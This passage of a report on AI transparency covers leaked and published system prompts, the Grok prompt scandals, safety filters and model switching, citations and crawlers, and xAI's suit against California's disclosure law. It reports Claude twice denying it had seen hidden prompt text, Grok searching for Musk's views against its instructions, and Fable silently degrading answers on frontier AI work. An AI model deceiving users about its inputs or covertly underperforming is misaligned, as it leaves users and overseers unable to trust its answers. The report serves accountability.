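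The model probably does not receive all of the leaked text at once, either. At a rough four characters per token, 953,659 characters is about 240,000 tokens, almost a quarter of the million that Fable 5.2 can handle in one conversation. Sending all of it with every question would be slow and expensive, so it would make more sense for the software to add each skill only when a task needs it. Willison got a description of a similar arrangement from Fable 5.1, with blocks for memory, search and other features that depend on what the user has turned on. If that is right, the same model runs with many different prompts, and a percentage based on every possible piece understates how much of a simple chat's prompt Anthropic has published.

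A more useful test is whether the missing text would change what a user does. Some of it probably wouldn't, such as the format in which Claude passes a date to a calendar. But tool definitions can contain rules as well as formats, and one of them, for building small web apps, is 37,794 characters long, more than the entire published prompt. In the leaked text, the definition of the tool for starting extra copies of Claude includes a rule that Claude must not use it unless the user asks, because each new copy is expensive. A customer wondering why Claude works through a large job alone would want to know about that rule.

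Other passages affect what a user can safely rely on. Claude must refuse to trade shares, transfer money or type in a real password, even if the user authorises it. Most surprisingly, 凤凰网 reports that the leaked prompt states that Anthropic deliberately trained the model to be worse at optimising code for AI chips, and tells Claude to be less confident about such code and consult outside documentation. If this is accurate, engineers who pay for help with that work have a strong interest in knowing about it, and Anthropic could disclose it in a sentence.

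Users can't reliably fill the gaps by asking the model. Claude's web app adds to each message a hidden note giving the current reasoning effort level. Claude twice denied seeing text that Pliny had placed in such a note, then gave an answer that showed it had read the text.

Anthropic could make its disclosure much clearer by listing every block of the prompt and the setting that adds it, even if it published no more of the prompt's text. Readers would then know, for example, that turning on web search adds search and citation rules they have not seen.

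### Reading a log of changes

Anthropic keeps old prompts online with their dates, going back to July 2024. Claude Opus 4 has three entries, from May, July and August 2025. The dates help users who notice a change in Claude's behaviour find out whether Anthropic changed the instructions. Neumann and colleagues note that one version of Claude's prompt allowed creative writing with sexual or violent themes within limits, and that a version a few months later prohibited graphic content of that kind entirely. A novelist whose requests suddenly failed could have found the reason by comparing the two prompts.

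Willison's software checks Anthropic's pages every day and marks any changes to the prompts, which a model from OpenAI then summarises. He chose a rival's model because he doesn't trust Claude to summarise instructions that may be influencing it. One change the software picked out for Fable 5.1 is easy to overlook because Anthropic removed text. The new prompt no longer tells Claude not to foster over-reliance on itself, not to ask people to keep talking, and not to thank them merely for reaching out, as Fable 5's did.

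Breunig noticed the same deletion and suggested two possible explanations. The rules might have made Claude end conversations too abruptly, or they might have reduced how much people used it. Deleting them would be a correction in the first case but a reason for concern in the second, particularly for users who come to Claude in distress. Anthropic gives no reasons in its log, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. A sentence from Anthropic explaining the deletion would help, even though outsiders could not verify it.

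A rule's deletion from the published prompt does not always mean the rule is gone. Anthropic dropped its rule for ending abusive conversations from the published prompt for Fable 5.1, for example, but the model could still describe such rules to Willison. The over-reliance rules are more likely to have been removed entirely, because Breunig found them missing from the leaked full text too, although Anthropic could have reworded the idea and put it elsewhere.

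Anthropic's log has also become harder to interpret. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, each model has had only one entry, because Anthropic no longer changes a model after releasing it under a given name. But a company can edit a prompt without changing the model, so readers can't tell from a single entry whether the prompt stayed the same or Anthropic edited it without logging the change. A line such as "no changes as of 1 December" would remove the ambiguity.

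The log can also omit a model. A copy from August 2026 has an entry for Opus 5, released in July, but none for Sonnet 5. Claude Marketplaces (2026), a newsletter for Claude users, dates Sonnet 5's release to 30 June, when it became the default model in Claude Code. If Sonnet 5 was also available in the chat apps, which seems likely, Anthropic's log was more than a month behind.

### The Grok incidents

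xAI's chatbot Grok provides the best test of a public prompt log, because its prompts caused three scandals in 2025 and the company began publishing them after the second.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in the system prompt of xAI's Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. There was no public log at the time, but Grok would show users its prompt. The Future of Life Institute lists the incident as political censorship through an unauthorised change, but dates it to 2024. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking for confirmation. In a post he later deleted, he added that "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason", because users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do.

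In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change and promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. The first release, on 16 May, covered the chat assistant, the DeepSearch research feature, a feature that explains posts on X, and the Grok bot that replies to users there, as listed in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025).

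xAI published the prompts as they stood after the incident, with no earlier versions. A commenter in a forum thread started by isaacfrond, *X Reveals Grok System Prompt*, pointed out that nobody could therefore see the change that had caused the trouble. The same commenter observed that a public file doesn't guarantee that the company uses the same text in its product. Both criticisms proved relevant within two months.

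In early July, Grok started posting antisemitic remarks on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". This time there was a log, and Neumann and colleagues use it to trace a week of edits to the prompt for the Grok bot:

| Date | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | An instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated | |
| 12 July | | Permission to be politically incorrect if the response is well substantiated |
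| 15 July | Lines about dry humour and tolerance of vulgarity | An instruction to rely on independent analysis, not the stated beliefs of past Grok, Musk or xAI |

Three days after removing the line about politically incorrect claims, xAI put back a milder version. Readers of the log could see this change, which the company might not have chosen to announce.

But the log was misleading about the cause. On 10 July, Willison reasonably guessed from the public record that the trouble came from the line xAI had just deleted, together with another telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Two days later, xAI blamed different instructions, including one that told Grok to speak bluntly and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". Willison searched the published history and found that this instruction had never been in it. xAI was updating the log by hand,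 and he suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went into use.

On 15 July xAI explained two other problems, and this time the log matched its explanation. When a user asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found a viral meme and answered "MechaHitler". When a user asked for its opinion, Grok sometimes searched for what Musk had posted on the subject. Willison (2025) linked xAI's explanation to the new prompt lines on GitHub. One was an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's own identity, which xAI later lengthened.

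Even a complete and current prompt log can't show everything a model will do. According to xAI, nobody had told Grok to search for Musk's views; the model reasoned that, as an xAI product, it should find out what the company or its owner thought. Someone who read the whole prompt would not have predicted these searches, which could be found only by testing the finished product.

### How much a prompt can change

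The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame a few lines of the prompt for Grok's behaviour, since a small edit doesn't make other companies' models racist. If he is right, xAI's training left the model easy to push into racism, and the published prompt drew attention to the part easiest to fix. Willison accepted the point but still thought the edit might have triggered the behaviour.

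Experiments show that prompts can bias a model in less dramatic ways. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), by Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, tested four models on 24 sets of reasoning problems while they played 19 characters, such as a disabled person or a supporter of a political party. The models rejected stereotypes when asked about them directly, but often did worse on the problems when playing certain characters. In some answers, they refused to do mathematics because they said the character couldn't. GPT-4 Turbo was the least affected, but still showed bias with 42% of the characters.

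A system prompt can also affect how a model treats its user. In *Position is Power* (2025), Neumann and colleagues tested six commercial models with information about people from 50 demographic groups, putting the same information in either the system prompt or the user's message. The models described people differently and made different decisions about them depending on where the information appeared. Users can see what they have typed about themselves, but usually not what a deployer has added, so they have no obvious way to notice the effect.

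These experiments used prompts the researchers wrote, so they don't measure the bias in any company's real prompt. Anyone can measure that if the company publishes its prompt and sells access to the model. A researcher could run Claude through the API with Anthropic's published prompt, remove one passage, and compare the two sets of answers. The test Gao and colleagues used to detect altered Llama models would also work here, but it would show only whether the answers differ. People would still have to read them to judge whether the difference is harmful.

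### What users want to see

Neumann and colleagues asked their 109 survey participants how much of a system prompt they wanted to see, and when. While 89% wanted some transparency, only 27% chose the full text. Another 23% preferred a summary, and smaller groups wanted explanations or information on selected topics. Most participants wanted the information at more than one point, with 60% wanting it when they first use a product, 55% after an update, and 55% in the settings.

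The participants overwhelmingly wanted disclosure, even though about three quarters accepted that publishing prompts could create security risks and 40% thought that someone might use the text as a political weapon. Some control over the prompt, mostly through preferences and preset options, appealed to 79%, but only 8% wanted to edit the text freely.

The results probably overstate public interest. Only 12% of the participants had not known that system prompts exist, and 44% used AI at least once a day. Participants also read an explanation of system prompts with real examples before answering, which may have made the subject seem more important to them than it would to someone who only wants help with an email.

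The preferences about timing are still useful because current practice meets them poorly. Anthropic publishes its log on a documentation site for developers, where few ordinary users would look. A short notice in the app after each update, with a link to the old and new versions, would suit both users who want a summary and those who want the full text.

### What governments can ask for

Governments have also begun to ask vendors about system prompts. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the visibility condition by disclosing the system prompt, but they may instead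 disclose specifications, evaluations or other documents.

The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 that gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. By default, an agency asks the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, material to help users, and a way for users to report problems. It can also ask for more detail on how the developer shapes the model's answers, including through system prompts. The guidance discourages agencies from demanding the most sensitive technical data, such as model weights. A vendor can give an agency the system prompt without publishing it, so citizens who use the agency's chatbot may never see it.

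The EU takes a similar approach to the most capable models. Under the safety and security chapter of its voluntary code of practice, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, developers send the AI Office a Model Report. The report must include the system prompt and explain which principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. The AI Office may therefore hold prompts that OpenAI and Google have never shown their users. A single report also goes out of date quickly if a company edits its prompt every few weeks.

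Neither set of rules helps much when the government writes the prompt itself. Two of the prompts that Neumann and colleagues collected came from software used at the US Department of Veterans Affairs to review contracts. No vendor's disclosure would have included these prompts, which averaged only 641 characters and attracted press coverage after the code appeared online.

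## Describing filters, model switching and retrieval sources

A system prompt can influence only the model that receives it. A filter may stop the user's question before any model answers, or the product may send the question to a model the user did not choose. The model may also rely on web pages that are not listed under its answer. Companies describe these mechanisms in system cards, help pages and social media posts, and a user may need all three to find out why one answer was worse than another.

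### What to disclose about a filter

Someone whose request triggers a filter wants to know which subjects the filter covers, what content it checks, what happens after a match, whether the product shows a notice, how often the filter is wrong and how to complain. Anthropic covers most of this on its help page for the Fable models. The filters target offensive cybersecurity, a large share of dual-use biology (work that could serve medicine or weapons) and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. Blocked cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, and the other two kinds go to Opus 5.

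The page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also gives examples of what Anthropic blocks (requests to repeat the model's reasoning word for word) and what it allows ("why did you do that?"). Honest users can learn from these examples how to rephrase a blocked request. Attackers learn almost nothing, since they could find out the same thing by trying both prompts. A company can tell users what they need without publishing details that would help attackers much more, such as the score at which the filter acts, its training examples, or a list of phrasings it misses.

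Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds a filter. Staff write rules that separate allowed content from restricted content, produce training data from the rules, and train a small model on the data. They deliberately have the filter block a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless, and at Fable 5's launch in June 2026 this margin included almost all of biology. Silicon Canals reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that the company put coverage ahead of precision so that it could release the model sooner.

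According to the Opus page, Anthropic is working on filters that also consider "a range of account trust signals", but it doesn't list those signals. Two people could then send the same words and get different results, and neither could tell whether the wording or the account had determined if the message was blocked.

Users also have few ways to complain about a mistaken block. They can report it through a feedback button, which helps Anthropic adjust the filter, but Anthropic does not promise a decision on the blocked request. Organisations doing legitimate life sciences research and people doing defensive security work can apply for looser safeguards, but a biology student with a question about toxins can only use the feedback button.

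### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compared

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes two filters that run in sequence. A fast one picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether the answer falls into a forbidden category. With GPT-6 Astra, ChatGPT prompts users to review a flagged action, so they at least know that a filter has acted.

According to Google's documentation, the Gemini API gives developers more control. They can set separate thresholds for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, but some protections, such as those for child safety, always stay on. Google also explains that the adjustable filters block content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe it is. In its example, a sentence about a robot that punched someone might get a higher probability score than one about a robot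 that "slashed me up", although the second describes worse harm. A developer who assumed that a strict setting blocks the worst content first would set the filter wrongly.

| | Anthropic, Fable models | OpenAI | Google, Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier model development, extraction of reasoning | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity | Harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content |
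| After a match | Switch to an Opus model, or block | Block, or pause for the user's review | Block, at the developer's threshold |
| Notice | Notice and model label in the apps; category in the API | Request for review in ChatGPT | Reason code for the developer |
| Published error figures | Relative changes for Fable; rates for earlier weapons filters | Detection rate for o3's filter | Change in unjustified refusals between models |
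| If wrongly blocked | Feedback button, verification programmes | Trusted access programmes | Developer can change the threshold |

The error figures are the weakest row because the three companies measure different things. In its April 2025 system card for o3, OpenAI reported that a filter had caught 98.7% of the dangerous conversations in a test. This detection rate doesn't count harmless conversations blocked by mistake, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro reports unjustified refusals only as a change from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it covers the model's own refusals, not any that a separate filter would add.

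### Error rates and a million harmless requests

A false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a filter blocks. Anthropic's researchers have published figures close to this for filters against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, on models that came before Fable. Sharma and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) that the improved version of their filters raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues got the refusal rate down to 0.05% in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, so for a million harmless requests these rates mean roughly:

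1,000,000 × 0.38% = 3,800 wrongly blocked

1,000,000 × 0.05% = 500 wrongly blocked

Suppose ten dangerous requests arrive along with the million harmless ones, and the better filter catches all ten. It blocks 510 requests, 98% of which are harmless. A filter can make very few mistakes per request and still be wrong almost every time it blocks one, because dangerous requests are so rare.

The average also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. If 1% of the million requests concern biology and all 500 mistakes fall among them, the rate for biology is 500 in 10,000, or 5%. A biologist who sends 20 biology requests a day would lose about one a day, while a novelist might never be blocked. A rate for each subject would be much more useful to both of them than a single figure.

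Several of the numbers Anthropic has published about Fable's safeguards could be mistaken for error rates. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. This figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, and each session may contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of being blocked, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

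Blocks were far more common than that on at least one programming test, Terminal-Bench, which sets a model long tasks in a command-line interface. Digital Applied (2026) found in the system card that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts hit a safety refusal and fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. Each attempt has many steps, and so many chances to trigger a filter. The 20.9% figure is more relevant than the 5% to someone planning to run Fable unattended overnight.

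In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology filter, and in its own tests biology-related model switches fell by about 85%. Users probably noticed the improvement, but they can't calculate the new filter's error rate without knowing what share of harmless requests the old one blocked. If mistakes also fell by 85%, a filter that had wrongly blocked 10% of harmless biology requests would now block 1.5%, and one that had blocked 60% would now block 9%.

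Anthropic charges for some requests that a filter blocks before Claude has written anything. These are requests about biology, distillation and frontier model development, the categories where Anthropic says its false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. Anthropic has evidently measured the rate for each category, then, but it doesn't publish the rates. Customers therefore pay for some wrongly blocked requests without being told how often this happens. Publishing a rate for each category would not help anyone get past the filter.

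Outside testers can't easily fill the gap. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time, so a score with them on may not stay accurate, while a score without them describes a model the public can't use. Testers can at least report the test date and the share of answers that came from another model.

### OpenAI's switching of sensitive chats

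OpenAI described its model switching in general terms before users encountered it. On 2 September 2025, it wrote that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. A week earlier, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide had sued the company.

Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some replies were in a different style. One user found the name "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model OpenAI had not announced, in ChatGPT's network traffic. Many of those who complained paid for ChatGPT largely to keep GPT-4o, and they objected to being switched away from the model they had chosen during ordinary emotional conversations. Nick Turley explained only afterwards that OpenAI was testing a system that switched models message by message, and that ChatGPT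 would name the active model if a user asked.

There is a fair argument for not telling users why the model was switched, since a banner saying that software has flagged a message as a sign of crisis could frighten or shame the person who wrote it. But OpenAI could still have labeled each reply with the name of the model. Requiring users to ask helps only those who already suspect a switch.

The September announcement also left out much of what users wanted to know. It identified the subject that would trigger a switch and the kind of model that would take over, but not the start date, the error rate or any way to opt out. Even a careful reader could not have told whether a flat reply about a bereavement came from GPT-4o or another model.

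### Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5

Anthropic did disclose its own invisible intervention, but in a paragraph of Fable 5's 319-page system card, where few users would look. When users asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, Fable would weaken its answers without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Readers found the paragraph within hours of the model's release on 9 June 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

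As Anthropic originally described it, the hidden safeguard was broader than the defence against distillation that WinBuzzer reported. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the passage in which Anthropic set out to limit Claude's effectiveness for "requests targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the infrastructure to train a model across many machines. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks with weaker safeguards.

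The limit would have affected 0.03% of requests, or 300 in a million, but nobody could tell which ones. Any engineer who got a poor answer about training infrastructure had to consider that Fable's response might have been deliberately degraded, so the secrecy made the good answers less valuable too.

The critics had different objections. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* says the visible switches for other subjects are frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and that the hidden limit is the damaging part. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. In a post on X that Fortune quoted, he proposed that the lab with the best model stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else use it.

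Within two days, Anthropic agreed to end the secrecy. It told Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and its ClaudeDevs account on X announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison quotes both statements in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. He welcomed the change, which lets users see when the restriction applies to them, but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

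Anthropic recorded the change in the system card's log on 11 June and replaced the description of the old safeguard. The revised card still has a section on whether the first version raised concerns for the model's welfare, so a careful reader can tell that an earlier design existed, but they need an old copy or a quotation such as Willison's to read the original wording. It would have been better to keep the old paragraph in the log, because people who used Fable during those two days may want to know what happened to their requests.

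| Case | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, sensitive chats, September 2025 | The model's name, if the user asks |
| Fable 5, frontier AI development, at launch | Nothing |
| Fable models in Claude's apps, since then | A notice, and the answering model's name on the reply |
| Fable models in the apps, switching turned off | A paused conversation, with the choice to edit or resend |
| Fable models through the API, default setting | Whatever the deployer shows after a block |
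| Fable models through the API, fallback turned on | Whatever the deployer passes on about the switch |

The last two rows matter because many people use Claude inside other companies' products. When a filter blocks an API request, the response carries a stop reason and the code 200, which normally means success. A program that checks only for error codes could treat the block as a finished answer and show its user an empty box. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows developers how to detect a block and set up a fallback, either on Anthropic's servers or in their own code. Anthropic records the model switch in the data it returns, but the deployer decides whether to display it, so a hospital clerk using a vendor's assistant could receive answers from Opus under the Fable name.

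### Abilities weakened in training

A developer can also make a model worse at a task by changing its training. This involves no filter or model switch, so no event could trigger a notice in the product. Users can learn about it only from the documentation or by noticing that the model is bad at the task.

Developers have disclosed such choices before. OpenAI said in the August 2025 model card for its gpt-oss open-weight models that it had filtered hazardous biology material out of the pretraining data. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented with reducing the model's cybersecurity abilities during training.

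The case of Fable 5.2 is less clear. According to 凤凰网's description of the leaked system prompt, Anthropic weakened the model's ability to optimise kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. Anthropic's own documents differ from this account. Its help page lists "kernel development for certain non-standard chips" among the requests that a filter sends to Opus 5, and does not mention training. The introduction to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) names cybersecurity and biology as the areas with strong safeguards.

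Such a disclosure would most naturally appear in the system card's training section. Mowshowitz (2026) read the 5.2 card closely in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences between this section and earlier versions. In the Fable 5 card, the section covers data sources, crawling and the general aims of later training, but doesn't mention reducing a skill. Anthropic may have described the change elsewhere in the 5.2 card. If not, it told users about a filter but disclosed the training only to the model.

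The leak is not proof, and the reported passage could be a garbled version of the filter policy. But the difference between a filter and weaker training would matter to customers. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so weaker training would affect both, and no verification programme could restore the skill. Anthropic notes that its app prompts don't apply to the API, so an API customer might get the weaker skill without the leaked prompt's advice to check outside documentation.

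An outsider could look for the reduction by giving Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 the same kernel tasks, but would have to discard any answers labeled as Opus 5's, since those come from a different model. If Fable 5.2 did worse on the remaining tasks but better at other kinds of programming, that would support the leaked account, though it would not show that Anthropic intended the result.

### What the links under an answer leave out

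When a chatbot searches the web, the links under its answer show the user where to check a claim, but they don't show which search engine supplied the results, whether a publisher has a contract with the company, how the system ranked the pages, or what else the model read.

The search engine limits what a chatbot can find. If the engine's index lacks a small journal's page on a CCR8 trial, the chatbot can't retrieve that page however well it searches. Anthropic did not name its search provider when it launched web search for Claude in March 2025. Within days, a software engineer noticed that the company had added Brave Search to its list of subprocessors, the outside firms that handle customers' data. Willison then found that Claude's citations for one query matched Brave's results, and that the search tool had a parameter with Brave's name in it. In August 2025 The Information reported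 that OpenAI had been using Google results scraped by another company, SerpApi. OpenAI's help page refers to search partners, but few readers would infer from this that results came from Google, its main competitor.

Companies are more open about content deals, because both sides like to announce them. OpenAI has publicised agreements with the Financial Times, News Corp, the Guardian and the Washington Post, among others. In the announcements, the companies generally promise summaries with links, but they don't explain whether a licensed article ranks above an unlicensed one on the same subject. OpenAI tells publishers that ranking depends on a number of factors and that it can't guarantee a top position.

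Search-enabled models can read far more pages than they cite. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), Strauss and colleagues examined about 14,000 conversations with such models. Perplexity's Sonar visited around ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers. Gemini also answered 34% of questions without fetching anything, and GPT-4o did so for 24%.

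A page that a model opens but doesn't cite can still shape the answer, or trigger a filter and cause a switch to Opus that the user can't explain. Not every such page needs a link, since some turn out to be useless. But a full list of pages opened, perhaps one click away from the citations, would let the user see why the switch happened and would take the company little effort to provide.

### Separate crawlers for training and search

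OpenAI and Anthropic use separate names for crawling training data, indexing pages for search and fetching pages at a user's request. OpenAI's are GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User, and Anthropic's are ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. A publisher that wants readers to find its articles through a chatbot without supplying training data can block the training crawler in its robots.txt file and allow the other two.

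The purposes of OpenAI's bots are less separate than their names suggest. If a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use one visit for both purposes, so the site can't tell from its logs why OpenAI collected a page. OpenAI also treats ChatGPT-User as acting for a person and warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to it. A publisher that blocks all three bots in robots.txt might therefore still find its pages used in an answer.

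Google combined the two uses more closely. In 2025 a site could use a setting called Google-Extended to refuse Gemini training and still appear in Google Search. But the AI Overviews at the top of the search page used pages that Googlebot, the ordinary search crawler, had collected. A newspaper that wanted to keep its articles entirely out of the model behind those summaries would have had to block Googlebot and disappear from Google Search, which few newspapers could do without.

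### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

A chatbot can also favour a source that no document mentions. In July 2025, shortly after Grok 4 was released, Howard asked Grok 4 for its view of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. It searched X and then the web for Elon Musk's views, and added other material at the end. Howard counted 64 citations, 54 of them about Musk.

Willison repeated the experiment in a fresh conversation, asking which side Grok supported and demanding a one-word answer. The steps shown on his screen included a search of Musk's posts for the words Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas. Grok answered "Israel". When he instead asked whom "one" should support, Grok did not search for Musk's opinion.

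That small change of wording suggested that Grok looked up Musk's views when a question was about its own opinion, and xAI later gave much the same explanation. Grok did this even though its system prompt instructed it to do the opposite and look for diverse sources on controversial questions.

The discovery depended on xAI's decision to display the search queries. In Howard's case, the citations alone would have looked odd, but a shorter answer with three respectable links could have hidden the same search. Displaying queries reveals little that a competitor could copy, and it can help users spot a preference that the company may not have noticed.

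### Audits of cited sources

Most preferences are too weak to see in one answer, so researchers collect thousands. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), Yang analysed more than 366,000 citations from models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. About 9% were to news sources, concentrated among a few outlets. These news citations leaned clearly to the political left, though the models rarely cited outlets with low credibility. The figures can't show what caused the lean, since the search index, the ranking, the users' questions and the models' own choices could all contribute.

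A citation can also be wrong. In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. Together, the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, even though the paper allowed OpenAI's search crawler and its owner, Hearst, had a partnership with OpenAI. The test was deliberately narrow, and people seldom use a chatbot to trace a quotation, but it shows that links need checking.

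In January 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews 100 news questions. ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58% of its answers and never cited the BBC. The BBC had blocked OpenAI's crawlers, which is enough to explain why it was never cited. The Guardian has a contract with OpenAI, but it also has a large website that anyone can read for free, and either could explain why ChatGPT cited it so often. OpenAI could resolve this by stating whether a contract affects ranking.

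## Deciding what to withhold and testing the reasons

Developers have good reasons to keep some things private. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4's dataset, and companies also worry about copyright suits, people evading their safeguards, users' privacy and contracts with suppliers. The problem is that a company may use a reason that justifies withholding one item to withhold several others. For example, publishing the phrasings that a filter misses would help an attacker, but naming the base model almost certainly wouldn't.

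### What xAI says its rivals would learn

xAI has made the most detailed public case for treating facts about training data as trade secrets. On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, it sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop him from enforcing the law. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) followed in January. In it, the company argues that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it develops and trains its models.

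xAI claims that the sources of its data, the amount, and its methods for cleaning and refining the data are secrets. To show that a source can be valuable, it gives the example of legal data. It argues that most developers would think of the courts' own websites, but some might also use Justia, a free legal website, and gain an advantage. This isn't very persuasive, since anyone building a legal model would soon find Justia. xAI's better example is a developer that assembles its own collection of briefs on common legal questions. A rival who learned that the collection existed could start building one too, even without seeing any of the briefs.

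xAI's argument for withholding the size of its datasets is weaker. It says competitors could use the figures to work out what they lacked, but a total doesn't show what the data are, and AB 2013 allows ranges. Cleaning methods are probably the most valuable information to a rival, because they show which data xAI found useful after expensive experiments. On cleaning, AB 2013 requires developers to disclose only whether they cleaned the data and why, so they could comply without describing the method.

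### The three constitutional claims

xAI's main claim is that AB 2013 takes its property. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court has accepted since 1984 that this can include trade secrets. Under California law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has tried to keep it secret. xAI described its precautions at length, including confidentiality agreements, access limited by role and time, and simulated security breaches. It then argued that the right to exclude others is the essence of a trade secret. Publication ends that right for good, and California offers no compensation.

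xAI also argued that even if the law wasn't an outright seizure, it was a regulatory taking. Courts decide such claims by weighing the economic harm, the character of the government's action, and whether the owner could have expected the rule. xAI pointed out that it began developing models in spring 2023, months before anyone introduced the bill. That is a fair point about Grok-1, which came out in November 2023, but much less convincing for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which xAI released in 2025, after the governor had signed the law.

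xAI's second claim is that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. It objected to the law's exemptions for some security, aviation and defence systems, calling them a proxy for favouring certain viewpoints. It also argued that California wanted to expose "biased" data and thereby influence what models say. According to xAI, consumers care about how well a model performs and can learn that from its model cards.

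Finally, xAI argued that the law is too vague. The law does not define "dataset", which could mean every separate download or the public internet as a whole. The company said it could not tell whether a high-level summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". It nevertheless posted a short summary the day after it sued, describing this as a precaution that revealed no secrets. It feared that California would find the summary inadequate and demand more.

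### California's answer

California replies that the law requires developers to disclose ordinary facts about a product. In MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), Bonta calls the disclosures "classic commercial speech" because they help consumers choose between models. According to Popular AI, the state also argues that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish.

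Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explains why a general summary might leave xAI's trade secrets intact. If xAI had invented a data-filtering rule that made training more efficient, for example, it could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted California summaries, and Hattingh thinks it would be highly unusual for information that general to qualify as a trade secret. He knows of no company that has won a claim of outright seizure over a trade secret.

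He concedes to xAI that the public's need for the information is less obvious than its need for a list of food ingredients, and that disclosure to a regulator might meet part of that need. But he adds that some risks become apparent only after publication, as when scientists discover that a listed chemical is toxic.

Supporters of the law often compare it to food labeling. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, calls AB 2013 "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". The comparison carries some risk for California because xAI cites a 2002 federal appeals court ruling that Massachusetts took tobacco companies' trade secrets by requiring them to disclose the ingredients of each brand. The Massachusetts law required far more precise information than a high-level summary, so the ruling helps xAI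 only if California insists on similar detail.

California's arguments are also in tension. A more general summary is less likely to reveal a secret, but also less likely to help anyone choose a model. OpenAI's California page contains little that a rival could copy or an illustrator could use. If the state accepts pages like that, the law hardly burdens developers but achieves little, whereas asking for more detail would make xAI's fears more reasonable.

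### The order of March 2026

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. He first rejected California's argument that xAI had no right to sue. The company faced a real risk of enforcement because it had complied only in part and the state would not rule out enforcing the law (PPC Land, 2026).

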